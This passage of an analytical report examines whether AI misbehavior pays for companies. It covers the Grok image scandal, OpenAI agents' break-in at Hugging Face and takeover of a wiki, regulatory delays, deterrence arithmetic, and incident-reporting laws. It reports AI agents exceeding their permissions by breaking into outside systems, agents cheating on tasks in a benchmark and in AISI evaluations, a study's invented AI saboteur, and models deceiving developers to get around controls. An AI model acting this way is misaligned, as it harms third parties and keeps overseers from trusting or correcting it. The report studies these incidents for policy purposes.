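Companies' filings disclosed a matching risk for about half of the incidents, but that figure is generous because a general warning counts as a match. For example, when Gemini told a student to die in November 2024, the incident counted as covered because Alphabet's filings had already warned of that type of risk. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

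The filings disclosed the risk behind 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a customer harmed by a faulty product can sue or leave, while no particular person can make the company pay when the public becomes worse informed.

Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise the risk warning in its filings in a way that referred to the incident, and companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks in January 2026 without acknowledging that anything had already gone wrong with one. The incidents may have been too small to matter to such large companies, as Allmendinger and colleagues suspect was the case for Alphabet. Lawyers may also have written the original warnings broadly enough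 to cover anything. We can't tell which from the filings, because they list risks but not costs.

A broad warning may be useful to a company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite another 2026 study, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. The warning may have already lowered investors' expectations, or the companies that list the most risks may be big ones, whose shares a single incident would hardly move anyway.

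### Private money and share offerings

OpenAI is connected to more incidents than any company in that study except Alphabet, but it was not included because it did not file with the SEC. A private company also has no daily share price. Investors put a value on it only when it raises money or is sold, and months may pass in between.

When a company raises money during a scandal, this shows only that investors were willing to put up with the bad news. To claim that it raised money because of the scandal, one would have to show that investors gave more, or accepted worse terms, than they would have otherwise.

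xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026 is at most a case of money raised despite a scandal, because investors had probably agreed most of the terms before it began. If Grok's downloads impressed any of them, it was more likely the growth of the previous year than a few days of January.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February is even weaker evidence, because Musk ran both companies. An independent buyer who thought the scandal had damaged xAI would have insisted on paying less, but the price Musk's companies agreed on isn't an outsider's judgment of whether the scandal raised or lowered xAI's value. This also makes it hard to test the French prosecutors' suspicion that somebody stirred up the controversy to raise that value.

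SpaceX's share offering combined Grok with rockets and satellite internet, so an investor might have bought the shares for the rockets while disliking the chatbot. The warnings about Grok in the company's filing don't amount to an admission that the scandal did the company much harm. A company wouldn't list a scandal as an advantage in a filing, so the absence of such a claim isn't evidence that the scandal didn't help.

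The law gives companies a strong reason to warn investors about risks. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data. Allmendinger and colleagues cite this as one of several cases that show the danger of presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. An AI company that warns in its prospectus that its technology is dangerous may hope to impress investors, but it would have to include the warning even if it expected to put them off, so the warning is weaker evidence of marketing.

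In September 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (Forlini, 2026) summed up a bad week for the two companies. Reuters had revealed the German wiki affair. Forlini had found that OpenAI kept changing the published test scores of its new model, Astra, within hours of announcing it. OpenAI called the changes routine. Two mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their private work to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. OpenAI denied this but could not rule out that data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. A former Anthropic researcher wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

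Even a daily share price would have revealed little about how investors reacted to the misbehavior. In the same week that OpenAI's agents misbehaved, people were suspicious of its marketing and it solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. An event study would have produced a single figure for the combined effect. Investors had good reason to care more about the mathematics than about the wiki, so a high share price would not mean that they liked both.

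## What has misbehavior cost the companies and the rest of the industry?

Authorities on three continents began investigating Grok soon after the undressing scandal broke. By early December 2026, none of the British, European or Californian investigations had led to an announced fine. Governments had not yet imposed most of the penalties they could on xAI and OpenAI, while the downloads and funding had arrived in the first weeks.

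### Governments and Grok

The quickest penalty is for a country to block the product, which cuts the company off from its users there without a trial. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that multiple countries took steps to block Grok soon after the image button appeared. Yet the number of people using Grok's features each month rose by nearly a third worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. The blocks must have covered too few people, or lasted too briefly, to stop that growth.

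A fine takes much longer. Ofcom opened its British case on 12 January, 19 days after X users first complained about the button. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company reply before it can make a final decision. In mid-October it was still gathering evidence. It had found that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, but this was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

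British law also limits what Ofcom can punish. The investigation excludes xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026), because the Online Safety Act restricts the regulator's power over images that a standalone chatbot creates. Ofcom can examine only whether X assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network. People made nearly all of Grok's images out of public view, so the investigation leaves out much of what Grok produced.

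The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. If all of that revenue qualified and continued at the same rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $327 million (10% × 4 × $818 million), an amount the division was losing every 12 days. A court could do more damage by ordering advertisers and payment firms to stop working with X in Britain, or internet providers to block it, but the law reserves such orders for the most serious cases.

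The European Commission's case depends on whether Grok counts as part of X. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission agrees, it can use X's own reports as evidence. The Commission had not announced a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

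In late 2025, the European Union fined X €120 million ($137 million) for breaches unrelated to Grok, including the blue checkmarks on X accounts, which regulators considered deceptive (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That investigation took two years. At the same pace, a case about the Grok images that people began making in December 2025 could not end before December 2027.

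Even then the dispute might continue. X has asked a European court to annul the €120 million fine, although the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court, its second intervention for one of Musk's companies in three months. Any European fine over Grok would therefore risk a quarrel with Washington, which may make the Commission slower or more cautious.

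On 23 January, 35 US state attorneys general from both parties demanded that xAI stop Grok from making sexual images of people without their consent and remove the existing ones, according to the North Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). California had begun its own investigation that month. Ten months later, Barmann wrote that there had been no update.

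### The lawsuits over Grok's images

Three teenagers in Tennessee filed a class action over the images in March 2026. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits that Barmann describes. Associated Press' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) notes that both attorneys general are Democrats. They want damages and stronger safeguards.

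In Virginia's complaint, Attorney General Jay Jones alleges that the company removed standard safeguards "to push its lagging product, Grok, to tens of millions of new users". The allegation is unproven, and it concerns sexual content in general rather than the outrage that followed. But if the case goes ahead, Virginia could demand internal documents, including managers' messages from the nine days before the first restrictions.

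Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days (41% × 4.4 million). If 1 percent of them counted as violations in Virginia, the company would owe about $45 million (18,000 × $2,500). If the court instead counted each misleading promise about safety, the total could be tiny. The court would have to count about 71,000 violations for the penalties to equal the $177 million increase in quarterly revenue from Grok and X subscriptions.

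The company's defense is to blame the users. SpaceXSI, apparently the new name of xAI, called the abuse material "abhorrent" and said that people who try to create it should be prosecuted. Courts do sometimes penalize users for an AI system's mistake. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) cites a case in which a federal court penalized two lawyers and their firm for submitting a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI paid nothing in that case. Blaming Grok's users is harder, because the states accuse the company of having advertised the feature that people abused.

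### OpenAI and the attorneys general

The states moved faster against OpenAI. On 3 August, 13 days after the company admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 15 states sent it a letter demanding an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, which, unlike the letter, a court can enforce.

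California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

California sued OpenAI in less than four months, but had announced no result from its Grok investigation after ten months. One possible reason is that OpenAI had made itself easier to sue by admitting the central facts and publishing a long technical report, whereas xAI blamed its users. Responsibility is also harder to assign in the Grok case, because Grok made the images at the request of millions of people, while OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in.

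Two members of Congress also questioned OpenAI about similar incidents. Such questions can embarrass a company, but they carry no penalty by themselves.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman was not a cost of the Hugging Face break-in, because the state sued in June, before the break-in happened. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that the state accused them of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while hiding its risks.

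### Early gains and late costs

The table lists the main costs beside the gains. The delay for Grok starts on 24 December 2025, when X users were already complaining about the button. The delay for OpenAI starts with the admission on 21 July 2026.

| Company | What happened | Delay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Surge in downloads | 1 to 4 weeks | up to 3.7 million extra downloads |
| xAI | Funding round announced | about 2 weeks | $20 billion, mostly agreed earlier |
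| xAI | Ofcom opens its case | 19 days | no fine by mid-October |
| xAI | 35 attorneys general write | 1 month | none |
| xAI | Teenagers file a class action | under 3 months | undecided |
| xAI | Virginia and Oregon sue | 11 months | undecided |
| OpenAI | 15 states demand answers | 13 days | none |
| OpenAI | Alabama issues a subpoena | 5 weeks | none |
| OpenAI | California sues | under 4 months | undecided |

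Regulators responded almost as quickly as users did, but a company can usually withstand an open investigation, and the burden is small compared with a $20 billion funding round. The company pays lawyers, and its managers have to answer questions. In Britain, it can also be fined for failing to answer Ofcom accurately and on time.

Governments sometimes act faster. South Korea fined the maker of Lee Luda about four months after the chatbot's release, but the fine would have been too small to matter much to a larger company.

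A late cost also weighs less in a company's decisions, because it might never arrive and because money in the future is worth less than money now. Suppose xAI had expected a 30 percent chance of the $327 million fine in two years, and discounted future money by 10 percent a year. The probability and the delay are invented, but with them the expected cost would be about $81 million today (0.3 × $327 million ÷ 1.1²). That is still more than three times the $24 million that xAI would have earned if a million people had subscribed for three months just to make images.

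The scandal may therefore end up losing the company more than it gained, even if it looked beneficial in January. A manager judged on this quarter's user numbers would see the gain and might leave before the fine. But neither the gain nor the fine is large enough to matter much to a company losing almost $2.5 billion a quarter.

The eventual sums could be far larger. In August 2026, 51 attorneys general announced a proposed $17 billion settlement with Meta over harm from Instagram and Facebook, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). That case was not about AI, and a court still had to approve the settlement. But the sum equals 85 percent of xAI's January funding round, so a coalition of states can threaten even a very well-funded company.

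Counting announcements is a poor way to estimate what companies will pay. Popchanovska and colleagues classified the responses to thousands of AI incidents, using one news article for each entry. They added four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Between 77 and 81 percent of the entries they classified, depending on the database, contained at least one response in the new categories. But the researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the responses, and an article from the first week of a scandal can't include a settlement reached two years later.

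They also argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the information that courts and regulators need. That delay would also postpone the company's costs. X's statement that the sexual images of children were "isolated cases" protected its reputation only briefly, but any fine has to wait while regulators establish the facts.

### Did users leave?

There is little sign that Grok's users left because of the images. Apptopia found that a smaller share of American users stopped using the app in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous spring. Some people who objected may still have left while others became more attached, which an average would not show. X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the same quarter, but SpaceX blamed a technical change. If even 25% of the fall was due to the images, advertisers penalized the company before any court did.

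Users may be more willing to leave over a company's decisions than over its model's behavior. Uninstalls of ChatGPT reportedly jumped in early 2026 after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon. Users were angry about a decision that executives had made and could reverse, not about anything ChatGPT had done. This would fit the experiments in which people blamed a company less for an algorithm's mistake than for a manager's, although the company loses most of that advantage when the algorithm is a humanlike chatbot.

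A jump in uninstalls also sounds worse than it is. Suppose 0.1 percent of an app's users delete it on a normal day, and four times as many do so on the day of a controversy. Uninstalls would be up 300 percent, but only 3 users in 1,000 would have deleted the app because of the news. Some of them would keep using the website or reinstall the app later.

For a market leader with 500 million users, even a 0.3 percent loss would be 1.5 million people. In the earlier example, the market leader gained only 100,000 users from a scandal's publicity. A boycott that looks trivial as a percentage could therefore drive away many more OpenAI users than notoriety could attract.

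No comparable public count exists for the agent break-ins. Consumers were barely involved in those tests, and the customers most likely to object were businesses, whose accounts do not appear in app data. A business may also need months to replace a supplier, so its departure would be harder to link to a particular week's news.

### Do people blame all AI for what one system did?

A scandal can also harm companies that had no part in it, which economists call a spillover. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether people think worse of all AI systems after reading about one that behaved badly.

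In their first experiment, about 720 Americans read about an office assistant. Half read that the assistant deliberately downloaded harmful software onto the company's computers to have an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues' work suffered and many were scolded. The others read that it installed ordinary software and did its job. The assistant was a chatbot in some versions and a person in others.

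Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law. They rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general on the same scale. A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans rather than just assistants. The table shows each group's average ratings. Higher numbers mean that people expected worse behavior.

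| Group that participants rated | After normal behavior | After bad behavior | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One bad assistant, human or AI, made people suspicious of other assistants of the same kind, and the first experiment found no reliable difference between the human and AI cases. But a bad AI also made people think worse of AIs in general, while a bad person did not noticeably change their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest this is because people know how much humans vary but see AIs as much alike, though they did not test that explanation directly.

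The damage to the reputation of AIs in general was large compared with the damage to the offender's. In the second experiment, the misbehaving AI's rating worsened by 2.79 points and the rating of all AIs by 1.10, about two-fifths as much. In the first, the rating of chatbots in general worsened by about three-fifths as much as the offender's. An AI company could therefore lose a good deal of public trust because of a rival's product.

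Yet even after reading about the saboteur, people still expected better behavior from AIs in general than from humans, rating AIs 3.61 and humans 4.15 on a scale where lower is better. AIs had more to lose because their reputation was better to begin with.

Manoli and colleagues cite similar evidence about incompetence. In 13 earlier experiments about mistakes in government welfare programs, with over 3,000 participants, people generalized from one algorithm's error to other algorithms more than from one official's error to other officials.

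The sabotage story resembles the break-ins of 2026 more than the Grok scandals, because the assistant harms other people's computers while trying to get out of trouble at work. But participants answered right after reading a short, invented story, and the researchers did not check whether the suspicion lasted or ask anyone to choose between real products. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for two years may be much less inclined to judge it by what Grok did.

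### How one company can gain while the others lose

The company behind a scandal gets nearly all of the publicity but only part of the distrust. In the earlier example, a small challenger gained a net 800,000 users from a scandal.

Now suppose its rivals have a total of 500 million users, and 0.4 percent of them give up chatbots because of the scandal. The rivals lose 2 million users, and the industry has a net loss of 1.2 million. The challenger still gains 800,000 users, and it has no financial reason to care about the rest of the industry. With these invented numbers, the industry loses users overall whenever more than 0.16 percent of the rivals' users quit (800,000 ÷ 500 million).

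A scandal can also help rivals if offended users switch rather than quit. Sales of other electric cars rose when Musk's politics drove buyers away from Tesla. ChatGPT had its biggest month for downloads in January 2026, at the height of the Grok scandal. The experiments make it likely that some distrust spreads, but the download figures suggest that it has little effect on what consumers do.

One company's misbehavior is more likely to affect its rivals through the law. A European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026, and it applies even to companies that never offered such a feature. A company that already refuses such requests will spend little to comply, but it may still have to prove that its safeguards work.

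Even if opinion polls found that the public trusted AI less at the end of 2026 than at the beginning, they could not show that these incidents were the reason. In the same months, OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, people worried about AI companies' finances, and people who had resigned from the labs issued warnings. Any of these could also have lowered trust, as could what people experienced at work or read about jobs.

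Asking people directly about the incidents would not solve the problem. People who have heard of the Hugging Face break-in follow technology news more closely than those who haven't, so the two groups probably had different opinions of AI before it happened. If a pollster asks people why they distrust AI, many will mention whatever was in the news that week.

Polls about the companies' leaders are even harder to interpret. People could dislike Musk for his politics, or Altman for the Pentagon agreement, as easily as for anything their companies' AI did. A survey could measure an incident's effect by showing a random half of participants a news report about it, asking everyone the same questions, and asking again some weeks later. The second round would show whether any distrust lasts long enough to drive customers away.

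## What would make misbehavior stop paying?

A penalty discourages profitable misbehavior only if the company expects to lose more than it gains. If misbehavior brings in a gain G, and a penalty F follows with probability p, the condition is:

pF > G

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker based the modern theory of deterrence on comparing the gain from an offense with the expected penalty. Suppose a company expects to earn $30 million from a scandal and sees a one-in-five chance of being penalized. The penalty would have to exceed $150 million ($30 million ÷ 0.2) to outweigh the expected gain.

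A penalty that comes three years later would have to exceed about $200 million ($150 million × 1.1³) if the company discounts future money by 10 percent a year.

A company also can't lose more than it has. If losing $100 million would bankrupt it, a one-in-five chance of a fine, however large, costs it at most $20 million on average, which is less than the gain. Raising the fine above $100 million therefore wouldn't deter it. The chance of punishment would have to rise above 30 percent, or about 40 percent with the three-year delay.

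Most companies, however, decide how much to spend on preventing a scandal, not whether to have one. Suppose $5 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a scandal from 30 percent to 10 percent. The testing saves money only if a scandal would cost the company more than $25 million on average ($5 million ÷ 0.2). Since the scandal also brings in $30 million, the expected penalty has to exceed $55 million. With a one-in-five chance of being penalized, that requires a penalty above $275 million. If the penalty were $200 million, paid immediately, the company would lose an average of $10 million per scandal and still save money by skipping the tests.

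These numbers are invented, and a real company can only guess at p and G. But they show why a penalty that looks large beside the gain may be too small. The main ways to change the calculation affect different steps between attention and money:

| Measure | Step it affects | Effect on a challenger with few customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fines tied to revenue | Profit, after all the other steps | Weak, because its revenue is small |
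| Product liability | Profit, as victims claim compensation | Strong only if it has money to pay |
| Removal from app stores | Installs | Strong, because it needs new users |
| Buyers' conditions | Sales to businesses and governments | Strong only if it wants those customers |
| Insurers' exclusions | Investment and business sales | Moderate, if investors notice the uninsured risk |
| Published comparisons | Opinions of the product | Moderate, mostly through business buyers |
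| Incident reporting | Attention | Weak for offensive chatbots, stronger for agents |

### Fines tied to revenue

Lawmakers tie maximum fines to worldwide revenue so that giant companies can't treat them as a small expense. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows fines of up to 6 percent of that revenue, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The table shows the annual revenue at which each maximum fine reaches $150 million, the amount in the first example.

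| Law | Maximum share of revenue | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% | $2.5 billion |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% | $1.5 billion |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% | $5 billion |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% | $2.1 billion |

A young company that relies on investors' money may have far less revenue than this. British law and the AI Act also set fixed maximums, but the highest is €35 million, and a one-in-five chance of paying that would not offset a $30 million gain.

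Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to the offense. Six percent of a year's revenue at SpaceX's AI division would be about $196 million at the rate of the first quarter of 2026, and $1.8 billion at the rate of the third. The increase came largely from data-center rentals, which had nothing to do with Grok's conduct.

Even a large fine deters less when enforcement is slow. The European Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. Meta can still examine the evidence and reply before any fine. According to the Commission, the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports, while scam advertisements got billions of views in the EU.

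The longer a company keeps profiting from misbehavior during an investigation, the larger the penalty needed to make it unprofitable. If misbehavior brings in $30 million a year for three years and the chance of a penalty is still 20%, the penalty has to exceed $450 million ($90 million ÷ 0.2), even without discounting. An early order to stop could therefore be more effective than a bigger fine at the end.

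Fines can still change what a company does. After its €120 million fine, X proposed remedies that the EU accepted, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

Vergnolle asks whether the Grok scandal means that Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has. In the formula, enforcement raises p, and new rules can raise either p or F. The new ban on AI tools that undress people probably mainly raises p, because it lets regulators concentrate on what the tool does. Under the DSA, the Commission has to judge how well X assessed and reduced a risk.

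### Product liability

Product liability lets victims claim compensation without waiting for a regulator. A new EU directive counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to hand over evidence, and they can presume a defect if it refuses.

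The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover every harm from a viral scandal. Someone whose photograph a chatbot sexualized would need a medically recognized psychological injury to claim, because a privacy violation alone is not enough. A company whose servers an agent broke into could not claim, because only individuals can.

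Separate claims are also unlikely to add up to much. Canceling a $30 million gain would take 10,000 victims winning $3,000 each. EU law allows consumer groups to sue on behalf of many people at once, which makes such numbers more realistic. But a startup without money or insurance might go bankrupt before it paid the victims.

### Removal from app stores

Apple and Google could act much faster than a court, because they control how most people install apps. By Similarweb's estimate, Grok had about 16 million downloads in January 2026, or roughly 3.6 million a week. Removing Grok from both stores for a week could therefore have prevented nearly as many downloads as the 3.7 million above its earlier trend. Some people would have installed the app later, so the lasting loss would have been smaller.

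Three US senators asked Apple and Google that month to remove X and Grok, but Apple still offered Grok in early February. The two companies had removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. Apple readmitted it a few months later, after Parler strengthened its moderation.

Removing Grok would have been more awkward because Google makes a competing chatbot and Musk's companies had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favoring ChatGPT in its App Store. Apple and Google would need to apply a published rule equally to every chatbot, or a removal could look like an attack on a competitor.

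Removal from app stores also leaves much of the business unaffected. People who already have the app can keep using it, and others can use the website. Grok's image button worked on X itself, so the stores would have had to remove X too. Business customers don't need an app store to connect to a model.

### Business customers, governments and insurers

A large customer can demand contract terms that discourage misbehavior: prompt notice of incidents, the right to cancel, and compensation for damage an agent causes. These terms matter even to a company with few customers if it hopes to sell to businesses, as SpaceX does with Grok Bot.

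The US government has enough money to influence AI companies as a buyer, but it hasn't always done so. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google similar contracts, and officials had presumably chosen all four before the scandal. But the department didn't postpone xAI's contract, so other companies had little reason to think they would lose government work over a scandal.

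Buyers also need another supplier to turn to before they can insist on safety, and the break-ins of 2026 left few well-known American suppliers with a clean record. A customer could still demand better terms from all of them.

Insurers can make misbehavior more expensive by charging more for risky products or by refusing to cover them. Since January 2026, the standard business liability wording that many American insurers use has included optional exclusions for generative AI. A company whose policy has such an exclusion must pay for harm caused by its AI itself, and its investors may demand more caution. Businesses that use AI may also be uninsured, which gives them a reason to buy from a company that promises to cover their losses.

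An insurer has a reason to inspect a company and require precautions only if its policy covers AI. Excluding AI from coverage also can't deter a company that has too little money to pay for the damage. Requiring insurance would do more to deter such a company, if insurers were willing to sell it.

### Publishing how often models cheat

Customers can't easily tell from news reports which company's agents misbehave most. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that never checks. A standard test can correct this by giving every model the same tasks.

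In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The results include:

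| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences near the top are uncertain. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a buyer shouldn't give much weight to its lead over Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

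A comparison like this lets companies get publicity by behaving well. OpenAI can advertise its 0.8 percent. Even a challenger with few customers to lose may care about a poor score when it tries to win business accounts. The test probably matters less to someone who wants a chatbot for jokes or sexual images.

Companies may also learn to do well on the test without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test questions private so developers can't train models on them. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Rankings also depend on which danger a buyer cares about. Google's newest models did much better at resisting hidden malicious instructions than at avoiding cheating.

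Buyers also can't simply insist on a model that never cheats. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in every one of its capability tests.

### What companies have to report

Most of these measures depend on somebody finding out about the misbehavior. Everyone can see Grok insult people on X, but an agent can misbehave in a private test without anyone outside the company knowing. Lawmakers have therefore begun requiring AI developers to report serious incidents.

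The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines that run from when the company learns of the incident. American states have written theirs into law:

| Rules | Usual deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
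| California | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and attorney general |

The European deadlines come from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and the American ones from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer reasonably believes an incident has happened, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

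New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes. The state amended it in March 2026 to match California's more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

New York's reporting duty can also apply to a challenger. It covers developers of the largest models whatever their revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But a model counts only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, so a small company that builds an offensive chatbot on someone else's model would probably not have to report.

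The state laws also define incidents narrowly. KPMG lists three examples: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Insults and sexual images fall far outside that definition.

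Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover" the break-ins of 2026. He wanted lawmakers to extend those laws so that the public would hear about the next incident, whichever company caused it.

The European rules are broader, and OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the German wiki its agents had taken over. But as The Next Web points out, agents filling a dormant website with posts don't clearly fit the code's categories. There was no obvious security breach and little measurable harm. A company that wanted to keep such a case quiet could argue it had no duty to report it.

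The penalties are small too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. A company that expects disclosure to cost it $30 million in lost business would lose less by not reporting, even if it were certain to be fined $3 million. The federal government may also challenge the state laws, since the president issued an order in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI.

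### Would routine reports make poor advertisements?

A legal duty to report could make incidents less useful as publicity. Companies can now choose a good moment to announce a break-in, describe the model as impressively capable, and get credit for being open. If they all had to fill in the same form within 72 hours, they would have less time to polish the story, and reporting would no longer be a sign of unusual honesty. Journalists would also be less interested if such reports arrived every week.

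Crash reporting for self-driving cars is a useful precedent. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report many crashes involving automated driving, and regularly publish the data. A company can't easily present one crash as proof that its car is remarkably capable when the same data includes hundreds of others. Anyone can compare companies, although crash totals mean little without the number of miles driven.

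The AI laws don't work this way yet, because the public can't read the reports. European reports go only to authorities, and California and Illinois exempt theirs from public-records laws. The states plan to publish annual summaries that combine the incidents and omit the companies' names. A company can therefore report an incident privately and still publish a more exciting account of it on its website.

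Public databases can't fill the gap, because they mostly depend on news coverage. The OECD's entry on Meta's break-in, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing*, is an AI-written summary of press reports, so it wouldn't exist if no reporter had found the incident.

OpenAI now publishes some incidents voluntarily. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains how the company would choose, investigate and disclose them. A regular series in a fixed format is harder to use as advertising than one dramatic announcement. But OpenAI wrote the rules, can change them, and decides which cases qualify.

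No one seems to have measured whether routine disclosure reduces attention. A researcher could count the news stories about each incident before and after a reporting rule took effect, comparing incidents of similar severity. If the tenth break-in got as much coverage as the first, that would be evidence against the idea that routine disclosure reduces attention.

### Does punishment encourage concealment?

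The main objection to penalties is that companies may respond by hiding misbehavior instead of preventing it. Suppose a company learns of a break-in from its own records. If the penalty is $200 million and outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering the incident by themselves, reporting it costs $200 million, while hiding it costs $40 million on average. Doubling the penalty would double both amounts, so hiding the incident would save the company an average of $320 million instead of $160 million.

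A fine could make AI less safe if it stops companies from reporting near misses. Popchanovska and colleagues describe an engineering theory that treats safety as a problem of control, in which lawmakers constrain companies, managers constrain their staff, and operators constrain the machine. Each level needs accurate information from the one below, and accidents become more likely when that information is missing or late.

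The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a lower penalty for those who report themselves can solve much of this problem. In the example, the company could pay $35 million if it reported the break-in and $200 million if it didn't. Reporting would then be cheaper than hiding, which costs $40 million on average. The misbehavior still wouldn't pay, because the $35 million penalty is more than the $30 million gain.

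However, the discount has to be the right size, and nobody knows the real odds or gains. If publicity, lawsuits and departing customers cost another $10 million whenever an incident became known, reporting would cost $45 million and hiding would cost only $42 million on average (0.2 × $210 million). A lower fine from one regulator may not help much if 15 states can still sue over the same facts. Other companies may have noticed how soon California sued OpenAI after the company admitted its break-in.

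Another solution is to make concealment less likely to succeed. In the same example, if the chance of discovery rose from 20 to 50 percent, hiding the break-in would cost $105 million on average, compared with $45 million for reporting it.

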